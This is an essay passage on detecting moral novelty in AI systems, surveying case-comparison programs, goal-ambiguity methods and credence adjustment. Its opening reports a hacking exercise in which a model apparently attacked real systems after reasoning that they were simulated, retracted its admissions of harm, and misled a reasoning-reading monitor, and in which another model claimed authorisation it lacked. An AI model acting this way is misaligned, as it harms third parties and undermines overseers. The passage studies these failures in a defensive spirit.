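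The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not been told there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should discount a few signs to the contrary, but repeated signs should still add up. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet. After seven signs, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so the July explanation can hold only if the signs were about as likely in a good simulation as in reality.

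A second experiment avoids that problem. Researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the setting was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior, which hardly changed when the belief did. The British case also counts against a purely operational explanation, since nobody there had left the internet connected by mistake.

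The misconfiguration was still a necessary cause, and both explanations agree on that. They differ over whether a well-behaved model would have stopped.

### Why noticing was not enough

Mythos 5 questioned its surroundings without any novelty trigger. Early in the run, it noted signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing its package there would be "NOT okay". In the same reasoning, it persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and carried on.

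This may have been a new case under the working definition of moral novelty. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming that they are in one. If things that look like real websites in training usually turn out to be fake, a system has little chance to learn how to act when a similar-looking site is real and can be harmed. Ventilators similarly separated two things that had gone together, a heartbeat and a working brain. Yet Mythos 5 could state the right verdict about a real attack, but failed to act on it.

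The model's answers to later questions show that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. In one replay, a researcher asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. It added that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful, but a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers should have been enough to stop the exercise, since the model had only a flag to gain.

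The research model deliberated much more. It spent about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and ran tests, but it reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of replays of that stage. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

This model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, allowing up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It might have had many more chances to stop. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 20 stretches about 68% of the time. But if the same cause kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

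The model did respond to the evidence. It never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it stopped every time they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. It also gave up more readily when new instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, doing so within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of that made no difference, but it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. A flag that meant only "this is unusual" would not have prompted the model to question its authorisation.

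Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Researchers told Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when this instruction was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. A trigger that fires once, at the start of a long task, may therefore have little influence by the time the model needs to deliberate.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet.

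A detector that scored requests on arrival would have found nothing unusual, because the opening prompts described a standard exercise. The evidence came later, in the results of the models' own actions, and copies of the same models could recognise much of it. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A detector would have worked best by ignoring the model's reasoning. Its flag would also have had to stop the model rather than prompt it to deliberate, because Mythos 5 had already considered whether the situation was real and reached the wrong conclusion.

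## Detectors that compare moral features instead of surface features

A detector that compares wording doesn't flag the care home's incident log because the log is worded like other office documents. One remedy is to compare cases by the features that matter morally, which would build premise 3 into the detector.

Researchers have developed parts of such a detector, mostly for other purposes, and have tested some more than others. Ethicists have graded a program that compares moral dilemmas. Engineers have tried methods for detecting when features that usually occur together no longer do, but on a video game and pictures rather than moral cases. A rule for lowering confidence in a moral theory exists only as mathematics with worked examples. Researchers often change one fact in a dilemma to test a model, but in the experiments described here they have not used this method to trigger deliberation.

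### Comparing a case with settled ones

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares dilemmas about telling the truth, much as a casuist would.

Truth-Teller does not read stories. Somebody first encodes each dilemma as a set of people, their relationships (from a list of about 80), the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm. The program then works in four steps:

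1. It matches similar reasons in the two cases and marks any reason that has no counterpart.
2. It labels reasons as stronger or weaker, depending on people's roles and how critical the consequences are.
3. It classifies how comparable the cases are and selects the similarities and differences to mention.
4. It writes the comparison in English.

In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers that his star player is three months too old. Fairness favours honesty in both cases. The program rates that reason as stronger for Victor, because a client places special trust in a lawyer, but lists a further reason for Terry, who would set an example to children.

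The program ranks one reason above another if its consequences are more critical. Otherwise, the reason must be stronger in at least one other respect (trust, duty, altruism or principle) and weaker in none. This avoids deciding how much altruism a given amount of trust is worth, but it sometimes leaves two reasons unranked.

But when the program compares Victor's case with one in which a murderer asks where his ex-wife lives, it labels the two dilemmas difficult to compare, because only one is a matter of life and death. It also labels cases incomparable if they share no similar reasons for the same action. A trigger could compare each request with every settled case and flag the request if none was comparable. McLaren and Ashley did not test that use.

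Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, but two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human-written one. The gap in averages is only a rough guide because the people and the program did not compare the same pairs of cases.

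McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, finds past cases and principles relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) begins with the problem that abstract principles do not specify the facts they apply to. When experts explain a ruling, they link principles to particular facts, and SIROCCO uses those links. It outperformed both a full-text search and a version of itself without the links. This is some evidence that comparing cases by moral considerations works better than comparing their wording, at least for finding precedents.

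Experts sometimes say when a type of case is new to them. In one opinion, the NSPE Board of Ethical Review, which considers the conduct of American engineers, noted that it had never addressed that specific type of case. It then turned to an earlier case about one engineer publicly criticising another. Designers could use such opinions as labelled examples to test a detector of moral novelty.

Whoever chooses the settled cases influences which new cases look familiar. *Case Repositories* (2023), a proposal for using past cases to align AI systems, notes that modern scholars rejected casuistry for its potentially manipulative qualities.

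### The incident log, feature by feature

The care home could describe cases more simply than Truth-Teller does, using five features: parties, stakes, consent, authority and reversibility. The settled case nearest to the deputy manager's request might be tidying the dates in a staff rota.

| Feature | Dates in a rota | Dates in the incident log |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Staff | The resident who fell, her family and the staff on duty |
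| Stakes | Somebody may misread a shift | Evidence that staff found her too late may disappear |
| Consent | Staff expect edits | The resident has not agreed to a false record of her fall |
| Authority | The deputy manager may edit the rota | She may correct the format, but not falsify a recorded fact |
| Reversibility | Staff can easily restore the right date | The true date may be lost if nobody keeps a copy |

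The stakes row gives the clearest reason to flag the request. To fill it in, the assistant has to know that a fall and its discovery are separate events, so two different dates can both be right. It must also know that the gap between them may show how long the resident lay there, and that people use such logs to find out whether care failed. The log supplies the dates, and a large language model has the general knowledge. The form gives the model a reason to use that knowledge on what looks like a formatting request.

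The detector flags the log as new if the settled cases include only harmless edits, because none of them match its stakes. If they include falsified records, the log will closely match one of them, so a useful detector must also flag cases that resemble a known wrong. The dialect menu passes because it has the same five entries as any other menu.

Filling in the form is itself a short deliberation, and the assistant must do it for every request. If each form takes a tenth of the effort of full deliberation, filling them all in takes as much effort as fully deliberating on 10% of requests.

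### Features that come apart

Another approach looks for features that always occurred together in training. Suppose that in every clerical request the assistant learned from, making the dates consistent also made the record accurate. The training then gives no evidence about which of the two the assistant should aim for. In the incident log the two conflict, because making the dates consistent would make the record false.

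The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for changes that make previously valid concepts break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a solution of the same name, which is to take a concept or goal from a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one.

One way to do this is to find several goals that fit the training data equally well and check whether they disagree about a new case. If *R*₀ and *R*₁ are two such goals, a trigger could flag a case *x* when

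|*R*₀(*x*) − *R*₁(*x*)|

is large. In the log example, *R*₀ rewards consistent dates and *R*₁ rewards accurate ones. They agree on every training case but disagree about the altered log. Several separately trained models might all learn the same shortcut, so this method deliberately looks for goals that differ.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere. Their algorithm, ACE, explored 50 test levels without any reward and produced both goals as hypotheses. One version pursued the average of the two. Another had a person choose between the goals by picking one of two images that represented them, and then practised on the test levels.

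| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat random movement and sometimes kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. ACE did clearly better. Its extra practice may account for some of the gain, although it was only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. ACE is also proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check.

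*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a simpler remedy in the same game. Even mild variety in the coin's position during training produced the intended goal. But designers have to know which feature to vary. For the care home, they would have to think of cases in which consistency and accuracy conflict.

Text can have the same ambiguity. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes restaurant reviews selected so that positive ones mentioned ambiance and negative ones did not. A model trained on them learned to predict a positive review whenever the word "ambiance" appeared, which is wrong when a review complains about the ambiance.

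A system that notices such an ambiguity can ask about it. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recall an apocryphal story about a vision system that was supposed to learn to recognise camouflaged tanks but, in the usual version, learned to recognise the weather instead. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* suggests that a person learning from such pictures might ask which category the teacher meant, or make new pictures that distinguish the possibilities.

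A teacher can answer that question about tanks because she knows what she wants the system to recognise. But a moral concept can split into several possible meanings when nobody has settled which one to use. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong explains that a concept can sometimes be extended to new cases in one clear way and sometimes in several. For example, when ventilators made the meaning of "dead" unclear, no supervisor already knew which meaning was right.

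The method also has to ignore trivial separations, such as the one between a resident's illness and the colour of her cardigan, so someone still has to decide which differences between possible goals matter.

### Lowering confidence in a moral theory

Context can also show that a way of reasoning is unreliable in a particular case. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, start with a credence *c*(*t*) for each ethical theory *t*, which measures how much weight it receives. The credences add up to 1. Each contextual factor *g*(*x*, *t*), which is above 0 and at most 1, then measures how suitable the theory is for judging action *x* in the circumstances. With *m* factors, the adjusted credence is

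*c*ₓ(*t*) = α × *g*₁(*x*, *t*) × … × *g*ₘ(*x*, *t*) × *c*(*t*),

where α rescales the credences for that action so that they add up to 1 again.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest overall well-being, favours the insulin because the robot predicts that the blockade will last. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions, favours the patient.

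The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably, so its credence in utilitarianism is multiplied by 0.1 for the insulin room. After renormalizing, that credence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13, and its credence in deontology is about 0.87.

To choose, the robot multiplies each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and adds the results. Utilitarianism gives the insulin 1 and the patient 0, while deontology gives the insulin 0 and the patient 3. The totals are about 0.13 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient with the adjusted credences, and 0.6 and 1.2 with the original ones, so the robot saves the patient either way.

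Context does change the decision in another example, which compares two forms of utilitarianism. Both rank the insulin above the patient, and the original totals also favor the insulin, 2.2 to 1.2. After adjustment, the totals favor the patient, 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that a whole class of methods can overrule a unanimous preference in this way. They defend the result as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A designer could instead treat such a reversal as a reason to deliberate.

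Novelty is one of the contextual factors they discuss. A rule against vehicles in a park may not account for an ambulance collecting an injured person, so they would lower confidence in rule-based theories in novel situations. The formula uses a value for novelty but doesn't calculate it, so somebody has to supply it.

The rescaling can also hide cases that both theories handle poorly. Suppose an emergency is too unfamiliar for the rules and too urgent for the robot to predict consequences. If both theories get a factor of 0.1, rescaling restores their credences to 0.6 and 0.4. The total before rescaling would be a better trigger for deliberation, because it falls from 1 to 0.1.

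Szabo and Modgil offer proofs and invented examples but no experiments. They do not claim that people adjust their credences by this formula or that AI systems should.

### Changing one fact

Several of the ethicists who graded Truth-Teller criticised its lack of "what if" analysis. A simple form is to change one fact and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

For the incident log, the assistant would first answer the request as it stands. It would then answer again, supposing that both dates referred to the same event and one was a typing error. Changing the date is right only in the second version, so an assistant that changes it in both has ignored the decisive fact. The assistant could also change a fact that should not matter, such as the dialect of a menu, and check that its verdict stays the same.

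The test can also examine combinations. If *v*(*A*, *B*) is the system's verdict score with two features present (1) or absent (0), the extra weight it gives to having both is

*v*(1, 1) − *v*(1, 0) − *v*(0, 1) + *v*(0, 0).

Testing each change alone and each pair of changes takes 15 extra verdicts with five features and 210 with 20 features. The larger number may be reasonable for an audit before release but not for every request.

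McLaren and Ashley (1999) used an early form of this test to check whether SIROCCO's search was sensitive to small variations in how a case was described. In more recent experiments that altered medical dilemmas for language models, researchers already knew which answer should change. An assistant testing itself on a new request also has to judge whether its answer should change, and it may repeat its original mistake in that judgment.

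### When the description is wrong

All these proposals depend on an accurate description of the case. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that machine ethics had not yet addressed how to give an ethical reasoner the correct input. A robot must also work out which facts are morally relevant (roughly, the frame problem applied to morality) and correctly infer what the people around it believe and intend.

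Truth-Teller avoided this problem by starting with cases that were already encoded. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) used a language program to turn dilemmas from psychology experiments into formal descriptions, partly to limit how far researchers could tailor the descriptions. But the relevant features are usually much clearer in a dilemma written for an experiment than in a pasted log.

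A language model can now fill in the care home's form from ordinary text, but it relies on learned judgment that can be confidently wrong. A model that recommends overriding parents who have already consented might well enter "refused" under consent, and the detector would then compare the case with the wrong precedents. Even a model that gets each of five features right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 77% of the time.

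The form does make errors easier to find. Designers can require the model to quote the words that support each entry and write "unknown" if there are none. They should also replace yes-or-no questions about authorisation with questions about who authorised what, since that kind of question led Claude Opus 4.7 to concede that it had no authorisation in the hacking exercise.

### What a fixed list leaves out

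A fixed list can omit the feature that makes a case new, as it does with the birthday card from the robot cat. The parties are a carer and a resident, the stakes seem low, and the carer is allowed to write cards. On these features, the request matches one for a card from a living pet. None of the five features records whether the resident knows that the cat is a robot.

A system that learns from examples still has this problem if people describe the examples with a fixed set of features. Discover magazine describes a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine and has to balance their health against their autonomy. The robot derives a general principle from ethicists' examples. If the examples record only effects on health and autonomy, the robot can learn from them how to weigh the two, but not that deception also matters.

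Combining lists from people and models might leave fewer gaps. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and models raised in 500 dilemmas. It then examines 100 cases chosen because they had a high concentration of considerations that apparently only people had raised. For every model, the considerations that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit than those that only the model raised. The model's were more often about practical wisdom and framing. The stakes entry, which flagged the incident log, may therefore need extra checking when a model fills in the form.

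After a case like the birthday card, designers could also add a question to the list about whether each person knows what they are dealing with. That would help with later robot cat cases, but not the first. An open question about anything important that the form omits would make the detector more likely to catch the first case.

Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that deliberation can reveal overlooked considerations that change how a system understands a case, so the weights it first assigned no longer apply. A detector may therefore miss some new features because they become visible only through deliberation. Deliberating on a small random sample of unflagged requests would uncover some of these features and suggest additions to the list.

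### Missing facts and high stakes

No description can supply a fact that the system never received, such as the court order that ended a daughter's authority over her mother's bank account. An entry marked "unknown" can prompt the system to ask, but an outdated entry that still lists the daughter as authorised looks complete.

The assistant can ask whether the daughter still has authority, or ask the deputy manager whether the two dates refer to different events. A specific question may settle the matter faster than long reasoning about incomplete facts. But the person making the request may be mistaken or have a reason to hide the truth, so an important answer may need checking against the original record or with someone else.

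High stakes can serve as a separate trigger, so that the system flags a request if either its novelty or its stakes exceed a threshold. This could catch the incident log even if training had covered falsified records. It could also prompt the assistant to check the daughter's authority before writing to her about a large withdrawal, even though the request looks routine.

This trigger would need an exception for emergencies with a settled response, such as calling an ambulance for a choking resident. It would also fail to flag the birthday card, because one card puts little at risk, even though sending thousands would amount to a policy of deceiving residents.
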